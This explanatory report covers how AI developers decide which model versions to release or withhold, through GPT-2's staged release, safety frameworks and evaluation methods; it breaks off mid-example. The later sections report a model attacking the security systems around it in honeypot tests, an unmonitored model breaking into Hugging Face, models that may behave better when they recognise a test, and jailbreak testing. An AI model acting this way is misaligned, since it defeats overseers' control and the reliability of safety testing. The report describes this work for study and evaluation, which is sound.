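# How AI developers decide which model versions to release and which to withhold

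## What can a developer hold back, and what reasons does it give?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta train more versions of their AI models than they release to the public. They sell some versions to anyone, offer others only to customers they have approved, and withhold the rest. The versions can differ a great deal. One may write working attacks on software when another refuses to, and one may need far more computing power to run than another.

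Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it. Developers usually give a model's size in billions of parameters, so a "7B" model has about seven billion.

### How one training effort yields many versions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples of text and other material through the model, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad general knowledge but hasn't been specifically trained as an assistant. During training, the developer saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints or, at some companies, snapshots.

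Post-training turns the base model into something a customer would want. The developer trains it further on chosen examples, then rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, with rounds of testing in between. The developer can make several products from a single base model at this stage.

Most companies don't publish the details of this branching, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in the United States, did so for its Olmo 3 family. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two base models, with 7B and 32B parameters. The team used these to make a "Think" model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, an "Instruct" model that answers directly, and a set of experimental variants for researchers. Training the 32B base took about 47 days on up to 1,024 chips, and post-training took about nine more. Partway through, the team ran two training runs side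 by side, merged the resulting models and used evaluations to decide which checkpoints to keep. In post-training, they ran each stage several times with different settings. Each of these comparisons produces models that aren't chosen, so even a modest project ends with many more sets of weights than products.

The Olmo team trained its two sizes separately. A developer can also make a small model from a large one by distillation, which means training the small model on the large one's outputs. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with its reasoning model R1.

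Another branch, the helpful-only version, follows instructions without safety refusals and exists mainly for testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's tests and risks, describes tests on several snapshots from across training: some with broad safety training, some helpful-only, and the final candidate for release. Testers use helpful-only snapshots because a refusal shows little about what the model could do if somebody got round it. For the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found that the helpful-only version fell well short of the ability needed to run an online influence campaign on its own, while the fully trained version refused to try. A developer needs both results because the first concerns the model's ability and the second its training to refuse.

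The version customers use has safeguards to limit misuse or harmful behaviour. Some, such as refusal training, change the model's weights. Others, such as account checks and filters on inputs and outputs, operate outside the model, so two products can share the same weights but behave differently.

### Four things to withhold

A developer can withhold a size. OpenAI did so for a time in 2019 with the larger versions of its language model GPT-2.

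A developer can release one checkpoint of a model and withhold another. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba published the weights of Qwen 3 32B but not those of its base model. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists base weights, intermediate checkpoints, weights adapted to a particular task and compressed weights as separate items, each of which a developer may release or withhold.

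A developer can withhold a capability of a model it releases. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, for instance, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It released Claude Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with some of these restrictions lifted, only to approved partners.

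A developer can also withhold a model's weights while letting anyone use the model. In an early case, OpenAI let customers send requests to GPT-3 over the internet and get text back, but never gave them a copy of the model.

Blocking a capability often depends on withholding the weights, because a user who has them can often remove the block. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people can disable a model's safeguards by retraining it on harmful examples. Removing dangerous material from the training data beforehand is about ten times as effective against such retraining as adding defences afterwards, though it may also remove some useful ability. So a developer that wants to sell a strong model with one capability blocked has good reason to keep the weights on its own servers.

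### From no access to open weights

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options in six levels, based on systems that developers made public between 2018 and 2022.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher | There is nothing to withdraw |
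| Gradual or staged | Depends on the stage | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Only stages that hand over no copy |
| Hosted | Use the model through a website or app | Midjourney | Yes |
| Cloud or API | Send requests from their own software, and sometimes fine-tune | OpenAI's GPT-3 | Yes |
| Downloadable | Run and alter their own copy | Meta's OPT-175B | No |
| Fully open | Also inspect and reuse the training data and code | EleutherAI's GPT-J | No |

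An API (application programming interface) lets one program call another. The API and the website both run on the developer's servers, so both are forms of hosted access, which means people can use the model without having a copy of its weights. "Open weights" covers the bottom two rows, where anyone may download the model.

The second row differs from the others because staged release is a schedule rather than a degree of access. A developer can stage a release by model size or by user group, and each stage is itself hosted or downloadable. Solaiman also treats gating, or choosing who may use a system, as a separate decision that can apply to hosted or downloadable models. Restricted access is gated access. General availability begins when any customer may use the model on ordinary terms.

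A developer can withdraw only hosted access, because every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's machines, and it can stop answering. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a host can also monitor how people use the model, update the filters, or cut off a single customer. Once somebody has downloaded the weights, the model runs on a computer that the developer does not control and may not know about. Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users but does not affect the copies people already have.

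A developer can withdraw a model quickly if it has kept the weights private. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. If it had published the weights, the order could have stopped only its own service, and others could have kept running their copies.

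Switching off a server still does not erase the answers users have already received, including any that a rival has collected for distillation. Withdrawal also works only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. Gated downloads have a similar weakness, because an approved researcher can pass the file to an unapproved one.

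A developer that starts with hosted access can publish the weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are published. This is much of the case for staged release, which the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says lets developers and defenders watch uptake at each step. Hosting is not always better, though, because it leaves one company deciding who may use a system, and that company may see everything its customers type. Outsiders also find a model much harder to audit when they can only send it questions.

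### The reasons developers give

Developers publicly give seven kinds of reasons for holding a model back: misuse, unsafe behaviour, unfinished testing, poor quality, the cost of serving the model, commercial advantage, and law or a government's request.

One reason for holding back a model or some of its abilities is misuse, meaning harm that a person does with the model's help. Anthropic gave this reason for Fable 5's blocks on cybersecurity and biology, and for limiting an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected defenders in April 2026.

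Another reason to withhold a model is unsafe behaviour, meaning harm that the model itself causes even without a malicious user. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, which the companies had struggled to make safe enough for the public, and a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the tests behind their accounts. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Withholding a model keeps it from most criminals, but does less to prevent it from evading control, because it is already running on the company's own computers. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, the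 site that hosts many open-weight models, to unreleased models.

A developer may withhold a model because it has not finished testing it, even if it has found no danger so far. Meta gave this reason in 2023 for holding back the 34B version of Llama 2. The reason should no longer apply once testing is complete.

Developers probably withhold most unreleased checkpoints because of poor quality. The discarded runs in a project like Olmo 3 performed worse than the alternatives, and that is usually the only reason they were dropped. Developers seldom announce this reason, and few people ask for it.

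The cost of serving a model can limit access to it even after launch, separately from any concern about danger. Anthropic expected heavy demand for Fable 5 and planned to include it in subscriptions for about two weeks, then charge separately for it until the company had enough computing capacity.

Commercial advantage is an even more obvious reason to withhold a model's weights. A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and a rival with the weights could offer the same model without that expense. Solaiman lists competition and intellectual property, alongside misuse, as reasons for withholding training code and technical details.

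Finally, a government may order a developer to restrict a model, or ask it to. The June directive was an order. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. A developer may comply without accepting the government's reasons. Anthropic said that the officials' concern appeared to be a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, and that other public models could find the same software flaws without any workaround.

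### Several reasons at once

A developer can withhold a model for several of these reasons at once. Keeping weights on a server, for example, hinders misuse and protects a product. The *SAGE Celer 2.6 Technical Card* (2026) describes a model family in which anyone may download the 5B size, the 10B size requires a licence or managed access, and the 27B size has a waiting list. Rollout of the largest depends on "safety, infrastructure readiness, and organizational risk posture", and an applicant on the list cannot tell which of these is causing the wait.

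Anthropic's limit on Fable 5 is harder to classify. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted a passage about it from the model's system card. Anthropic had made the model less effective at helping users build advanced language models, and gave the safety reason that recent models can speed up their own development. In the same passage, Anthropic pointed out that its terms already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article on the launch, the model at first gave the weaker help without telling the user, and Anthropic later modified the limit. The limit could well have been both a safety measure and a commercial one, and the passage does not make clear which purpose mattered more.

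A reason is decisive if the developer would have chosen differently without it. This is a stronger condition than being true, and a developer can state a true reason that made no difference. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a formula that makes the gap easy to see. A private laboratory picks the release policy *r* with the highest value of

*U*(*r*) = *π*(*r*) − *χJ*(*r*)

where *π* is profit, *J* is the total harm to society (with later harm counting for less) and *χ* is the share of that harm which the laboratory takes into account. Commey's social planner counts all of the harm, along with benefits that never reach the laboratory's accounts.

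A laboratory can give a true reason for withholding a model's weights even if that reason did not affect its decision, and the public cannot tell whether it did from the decision and announcement alone. In an invented example, hosting a model earns 10 and causes harm of 20, while publishing its weights earns 4 and causes harm of 50. The laboratory counts a tenth of the harm, so hosting scores 10 − 2 = 8 and publishing scores 4 − 5 = −1. It hosts the model and can truthfully announce that open weights would have more than doubled the harm. But it would have made the same choice if it had ignored harm, because hosting earns more. If publishing earned 12 instead, it would score 12 − 5 = 7, so the laboratory would still host the model and could make the same announcement. In that case, harm would have determined the decision, because publishing would earn more than hosting.

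Developers often don't announce their reasons. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) scored ten major developers on what they disclosed and found that most did not explain how or why they had made certain release decisions. Companies that defended their secrecy often cited both their market position and danger to society. Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety. Anthropic answered that it may slow down or hold back even if doing so hurts its own interests, and OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

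Outsiders can roughly test a developer's stated reason by seeing what the developer does once that reason is gone. The US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June 2026, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned the next day. That is good evidence that the government's order, rather than an undisclosed motive, had kept the models offline. Few cases are this clear. When a developer improves its safeguards and adds server capacity in the same month, either change could explain the release that follows.

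## What did releasing GPT-2 one size at a time show?

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a sentence or two, GPT-2 could continue for a page in mostly coherent prose, although a good sample usually took a few tries. Developers at the time normally published the weights of their research models. OpenAI published only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million parameters, and released the other three over the next nine months. (It first counted the smaller three as 117, 345 and 762 million, so older accounts use those figures.)

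### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI said it held back the larger sizes because of concerns about misuse. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it worried that people would use such models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", including misleading news articles, impersonation and spam. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* says OpenAI called the model "too dangerous to release", but that phrase is not in the announcement. OpenAI described the decision as an experiment and wrote that it was not sure it was right.

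The announcement had no schedule for releasing the larger sizes either. OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy publicly after six months. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, when it released the second size.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | OpenAI's reason for releasing this size | What might change the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Researchers could experiment with a much weaker model | Nothing specific |
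| May | 355 million | It carried much less risk than the largest size, and many others could already train a model like it | Research on bias, detection and misuse |
| August | 774 million | Monitoring had found useful applications and no malicious use | A partner's findings, or malicious use of this size |
| November | 1.5 billion | It would help people detect GPT-2's output, and readers found its text only slightly more credible than the 774M model's | This was the last step |

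OpenAI listed many things it would consider, such as how easily people could get coherent text from each size and how soon others would publish a copy. Outsiders could read its reasons at each step, but they had no rule to check them against because OpenAI never named a result that would stop the next release.

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

OpenAI gathered its evidence in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, whose final version appeared in November 2019. Irene Solaiman, its first author, later devised the six-level scale of release options. Four outside research groups had access to the larger models before the public did and contributed some of the work.

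Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people whether they found news articles credible. In one group, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had selected the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the result reflects the work of both the model and a human editor. OpenAI wrote in August that results like this made it more cautious about releasing language models.

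In a later Cornell survey, readers gave text from the 355M model an average credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the 774M model 6.72 and the 1.5B model 6.91. Each step roughly doubled the number of parameters, but the first added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19. OpenAI said in November that the small second gain made it more inclined to release the largest model. That is a reasonable reading, though OpenAI had not said beforehand what gain would have been too large. A bigger model could also help a propagandist even if its best articles were no more convincing, because needing fewer attempts per usable article would make it cheaper to run at scale.

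GPT-2's output became harder to detect as the models grew. OpenAI first tried a simple classifier based on the words and word pairs in a text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* reports that this classifier distinguished GPT-2's output from human writing with 88% accuracy for the smallest model and 74% for the largest, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when the models chose each word only from the 40 most likely candidates, which makes text unusually predictable. A stronger detector, built by retraining another language model called RoBERTa, reached about 95% accuracy on the largest model's output.

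OpenAI thought that a working detection system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. At 95%, false alarms can outnumber correct detections. Suppose that 10,000 of a million posts are machine-written, and that the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds. It would catch 9,500 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. At 99.9%, it would flag only 990 human posts.

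Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism tested a more specific threat. They fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further) on material from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. Automatic detectors did poorly on this propaganda, although they could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that somebody was using a model. The experiment showed that an extremist group could generate propaganda this way, but did not measure whether it would persuade anyone or whether any group wanted to try.

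OpenAI also looked for misuse by monitoring public forums. It found people discussing how they might use GPT-2 for high-volume schemes such as spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for doing so and no actual cases. Most of this discussion had died down by May. The method was limited because users ran their own copies of GPT-2, so OpenAI could not see what they typed. A capable group with a reason to hide would have been the least likely to post on a public forum, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

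### From the small models to the large one

Staged release by size assumes that developers can learn something about the next larger model from experience with a smaller one. This was partly true for GPT-2. Larger models wrote text that was more credible and harder to detect, and both trends went in the direction OpenAI had expected.

The amounts were harder to predict from the smaller models. If credibility had kept rising at the rate seen between 355M and 774M, the largest model would have scored about 7.3. It scored 6.91, which nobody could have known without testing it. That projection would have overstated the risk, but anyone who judged detection by the smallest model's 88% would have been too optimistic about the largest. Detectors also transferred better from larger models to smaller ones than the reverse. OpenAI found that training a detector on a larger model's output made it more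 accurate and robust, so a defender who had only the small models was at a disadvantage.

Most of this evidence did not depend on releasing the smaller models to the public. The Cornell and Middlebury groups worked under private agreements, and OpenAI ran the detection tests itself. In May it also published about 250,000 text samples from each size and sampling method, including the two sizes it was still withholding, so outsiders could study detection without the weights. The public releases added a chance to watch for misuse and gave other people time to react.

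### Grover and the copies

Other researchers used that time to build models of their own. In late May, a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI published Grover, a GPT-2-style model trained to write fake news. People in the team's tests rated its propaganda more trustworthy than propaganda by human writers. The team also built detectors from the same models and argued that a good generator was the best basis for a defence.

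Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, disagreed with OpenAI's policy but partly followed it. *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's thesis based on interviews with people involved, reports that the team published its smaller generators, its detectors and its training code. The team gave the largest generator only to researchers who asked by email, after Zellers had looked up their names on Google. Zellers thought that keeping researchers from studying such models was the greater danger. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered his group only a demonstration of a mid-sized GPT-2, without the weights or control over how the model picked its words. The team released the largest Grover in September, reasoning that several similar models were already public.

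In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced that he had reproduced the largest GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy estimated that the work took about 200 hours and €600–800, plus free computing time from Google. OpenAI staff spoke with him for an hour without changing his mind, but he was then persuaded by Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI safe. Shlegeris argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that researchers needed a habit of respecting each other's caution before somebody built something worse. In a later post, quoted in *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, Leahy wrote that delaying a release for more evaluation "should be the norm rather than the exception."

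Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than he had believed. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction test where lower scores are better, it scored 109.47 against GPT-2's 8.63. He wrote in the *Addendum* to his posts that the model was probably less dangerous than the 124M model anyone could already download. His case is some evidence that an appeal to shared norms can persuade a stranger to withhold a model, but withholding this one kept very little from the public.

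On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774M model, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues published a real substitute for the 1.5B model in *OpenGPT-2*. They released the weights of a model of the same size that did about as well as OpenAI's on most tests. Two master's students with no experience in language modelling had built the model by adapting Grover's code, using about $50,000 worth of computing per training run. Aaron Gokaslan told Shevlane that a patient person could have done it for under $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a 1.6B model that gave users more control over the style and subject of the text.

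Shevlane calls the staged release "a partial success" and estimates that it kept a comparable model from malicious users for four to seven months. Several companies cooperated. Hugging Face said it would not release a larger model until OpenAI did, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs did the same, though it said it thought people exaggerated the fake-news risk. But OpenAI's limits on research access also helped lead others to copy the model. The Brown students had wanted to study GPT-2 but could not get it, and the Grover team, whose code they used, was dissatisfied with the access it had been offered. Google gave Leahy and the Brown students free computing, partly, Shevlane thinks, to advertise its chips. The delay therefore depended on companies and students who had no duty to maintain it.

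### Publicity or rehearsal?

Many academics suspected from the start that OpenAI wanted attention. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, some of whom saw no reason for the secrecy except media hype. In tweets collected by Packt Hub, the AI researcher Mark Riedl called the decision a "win-win-win for OpenAI" because the work was good, it seemed more impressive when nobody could test it, and OpenAI got a chance to talk about saving the world. Anima Anandkumar, another researcher, objected that other groups were doing similar work and that OpenAI was making science harder to reproduce.

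OpenAI's defenders answered that somebody had to practise handling risky research. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse what they released. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that the field would need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one because none existed. In the same article, Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release was not much use for a model so easy to copy, but might set a precedent.

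The interviews in Shevlane's thesis support the rehearsal account. A senior OpenAI employee said that staff had worried about misuse while GPT-2 was still in training, and that some had urged the company not to release it before the American elections of November 2018. The same employee said the decision was also "a symbolic thing", meant to change publication habits before they mattered more. OpenAI had noticed that Google was working on similar text generators, and wanted to frame the subject first. On this account, OpenAI did want attention, but for the norm. These recollections come from people with an interest in the company's reputation, but the nine months of surveys, detection research and partner agreements also suggest that the staged release was more than a publicity stunt.

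The charge was hard to dispel in any case because, as Shevlane points out, a developer that calls its model newly dangerous is also calling it newly capable, and researchers compete for credit for new capabilities. The rehearsal defence also casts doubt on OpenAI's original explanation. If the stakes were low enough for practice, the misuse risk that OpenAI put first in February may not have been the deciding reason.

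### No misuse, and nothing to compare with

OpenAI found no serious misuse at any stage. The delay may have prevented some, GPT-2 may have been too weak to be worth misusing, or people may have misused it where OpenAI could not see. The record does not show which explanation is right, because nobody released a similar model all at once in February 2019 for comparison. The closest comparison was accidental, since anyone could download the Brown students' version for about eleven weeks before OpenAI published the 1.5B model. OpenAI still reported no strong evidence of misuse. This suggests the last stage of withholding prevented little, although eleven weeks is a short time for a new tool to spread and OpenAI's monitoring was no better than before.

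The absence of misuse in 2019 does not show that the worry was wrong about later models. In *GPT-2 five years later*, Willison (2024) quoted a retrospective by Clark on how someone can be right about what will happen but wrong about when. Willison noted that training a GPT-2-class model cost around $20 by then.

OpenAI also never had to use staged release for its main purpose, which is to stop when a stage goes badly. If the 774M model had been used in a propaganda campaign that autumn, OpenAI could have withheld the largest model. But it could not have recalled the 774M weights, and the Brown students' 1.5B model was already online.

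## What evidence is supposed to decide whether a model is released?

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages without naming a test result that would have stopped the release. Since 2023, the largest developers have published safety frameworks meant to fill that gap. In a framework, a company names dangerous abilities in advance, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and states what it will do once a model has one. The level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards is called a capability threshold.

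The companies wrote these frameworks themselves and can change them. The frameworks cover only the most severe harms, and companies keep separate documents for their legal duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for instance, addresses legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently from the company's safety framework.

### From checkpoint to sign-off

A developer must first choose which checkpoint to test. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google runs a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model to outsiders. When more training produces a new version, Google looks at that version's origin, size and benchmark scores, and repeats the full assessment if the improvement could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk. It measures improvement from the last version it fully assessed, so a run of small gains should eventually trigger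 a new assessment.

Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do. They often use a helpful-only version and give it software tools, extra computing time and many attempts. The number of attempts matters because a model that solves a task one time in five has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent tries. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques of this kind, though it thought it was unlikely to have missed much.

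The developer also needs a margin for error, because a model can improve between tests. Anthropic's original policy called for a sixfold "scaling buffer" between the models it tested and the threshold. According to the changelog of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation did not allow it to predict the right size with confidence. Google instead sets "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment.

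If a model stays below every threshold, the developer can release it as far as these risks are concerned. Otherwise the developer must test the model's safeguards, partly by having people try jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Even if a model refuses 95% of disguised requests, somebody who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting through at least once, assuming each attempt is independent. Real attempts are not independent, and a host can ban an account after the third try, so the developer needs to test refusals, monitoring and account checks together.

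The last steps are to judge how much risk remains and decide whether to accept it. For a model at one of its most serious levels, Google also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the evidence shows the risk is acceptable. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis."

### How each kind of evidence can mislead

Automated benchmarks are practical to run on many checkpoints and can show rapid change. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. But a benchmark stops being informative once models get almost everything right, and a model may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both problems. Its Astra model scored 100% on a test of writing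 attacks for known software flaws, and OpenAI, worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, built another test from 20 flaws disclosed more recently.

In expert red teaming, specialists try to break a model's safeguards or get it to do something dangerous under controlled conditions. They can look for abilities that no benchmark covers. OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system, a test much closer to the danger OpenAI worries about than an exam is. A successful attack shows that the model has the ability, but a failed one may only mean that the experts ran out of time or ideas.

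Automation can supply more attempts to get past a model's safeguards. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 Anthropic met its goal of building a system that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic made the comparison only on its biological weapons classifiers, so the result may not carry over to other safeguards.

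A trial that compares people with and without the model comes closest to measuring how much danger the model adds. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give both the same task and let only one group use the model. Such trials are slow and often small. Suppose 6 of 20 people succeed without the model and 10 of 20 succeed with it. The apparent gain is 20 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −10 to +50. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use safer tasks, which may be easier or harder than making one.

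The result also depends on which tools the comparison group may use. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's threshold for biology and chemistry, which measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google's baseline is a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world with only the best models of 2023. If a developer compared each model only with the one before, many small gains could add up to a serious danger without any single model crossing the threshold. A fixed baseline avoids this, but it gets harder to recreate every year because fewer volunteers are used to working without AI.

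Outside testers have less reason to favour the developer, but they depend on it for access. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, using a private version and other confidential data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. The review appeared on 5 November and covered models that existed on 15 July, so it came too late to affect the decisions Anthropic had already made about them.

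Besides testing what a model can do, developers test whether it is misaligned, meaning that it tends to pursue goals they did not intend. One method is a honeypot, a fake opportunity to misbehave. OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated network, where they could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. A model that misbehaves in none of 100 tests could still misbehave about 3% of the time, which is a lot for a model that millions of people use.

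That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, but a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its argument. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that the models it assessed have severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment. One supporting argument, from its experience with adversarially designed training, justifies only a judgment of "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on combining several weaker pieces of evidence.

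### Four companies' rules

The table compares version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy (July 2026) with version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), version 3.1 of Google's framework (April 2026), and the February 2025 version of Meta's Frontier AI Framework. Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on 2 December.

| | Thresholds | What crossing one requires | Who decides | Does it cover internal use? |
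|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons; misaligned models in high-stakes settings; automated AI research | Planned safeguards and published risk analysis; stricter industry-wide measures are recommendations | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes, mainly through risk reports on the more dangerous internal models |
| OpenAI | High and Critical levels for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | At High, sufficient safeguards before deployment; at Critical, during development too | Company leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Fully at Critical, partly at High |
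| Google | Critical levels for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and AI research; lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for stealth | Safeguards and a judgement that the remaining risk is acceptable; a safety case at critical levels | "The appropriate governance function" | Only high-risk internal use, and only for AI research and misalignment |
| Meta | Moderate, High and Critical risk for cyberattack and for chemical and biological weapons | At High, no release until safeguards lower the risk; at Critical, a halt to development | Company leadership | Yes, by limiting who may use the model at High and Critical |

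Anthropic's rules have changed the most. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It now writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

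Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases. If it has a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will delay until it can too. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the rewrite, anticipated objections from some readers to the loss of "hard commitments", but pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its policy.

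Anthropic's table of thresholds has no entry for cyberattacks, the main misuse concern behind its restriction of Claude Mythos Preview. A developer can withhold a model over a danger that its framework has no threshold for, so outsiders can't predict every restriction by reading the framework.

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattack if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, can recommend approval, more testing or stronger protections. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and a board committee oversees it.

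OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework, most of which dated from 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). It still used the existing definition of Critical when it classified Astra on 1 September. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

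A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released. In February 2026, OpenAI began releasing models that it treated as High in cybersecurity. When it classified Astra as its first Critical model, it concluded in the same announcement that the safeguards were sufficient for release. The threshold determines how much protection a model needs, and the release decision depends on whether the company believes it has provided enough. Evidence about safeguards is therefore at least as important as evidence about capability, although a safeguard can fail in ways that testers didn't try.

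The rules are weaker for models used inside the company. Google requires safeguards against misuse only for external deployment, because it thinks background checks and access restrictions deal adequately with misuse by its staff. It may also skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers. When Anthropic decides that an internal model is significantly riskier, it publishes an analysis within 30 days, but this doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the model's use.

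A rule for internal use also fails if the company misjudges the model. Constantin reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring during reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its most capable models. This monitoring uses about 20% extra computing. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

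### "Cannot rule out"

On 7 August 2026, before it had classified Astra as Critical, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections and gathered more evidence.

Under a "cannot rule out" standard, a developer takes precautions unless tests give good reason to believe that a model isn't dangerous, rather than waiting for tests to show that it is. This moves the burden of proof from people who fear the model to people who want to release it. OpenAI largely took the opposite approach with GPT-2, when it treated the lack of observed misuse as a reason to release the next larger version.

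An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that staff think there is a 30% chance that a model has some dangerous ability. Their test would detect the ability 80% of the time if the model had it, and would give a false alarm 5% of the time if it didn't. The test finds nothing. The chance that the model has the ability anyway is

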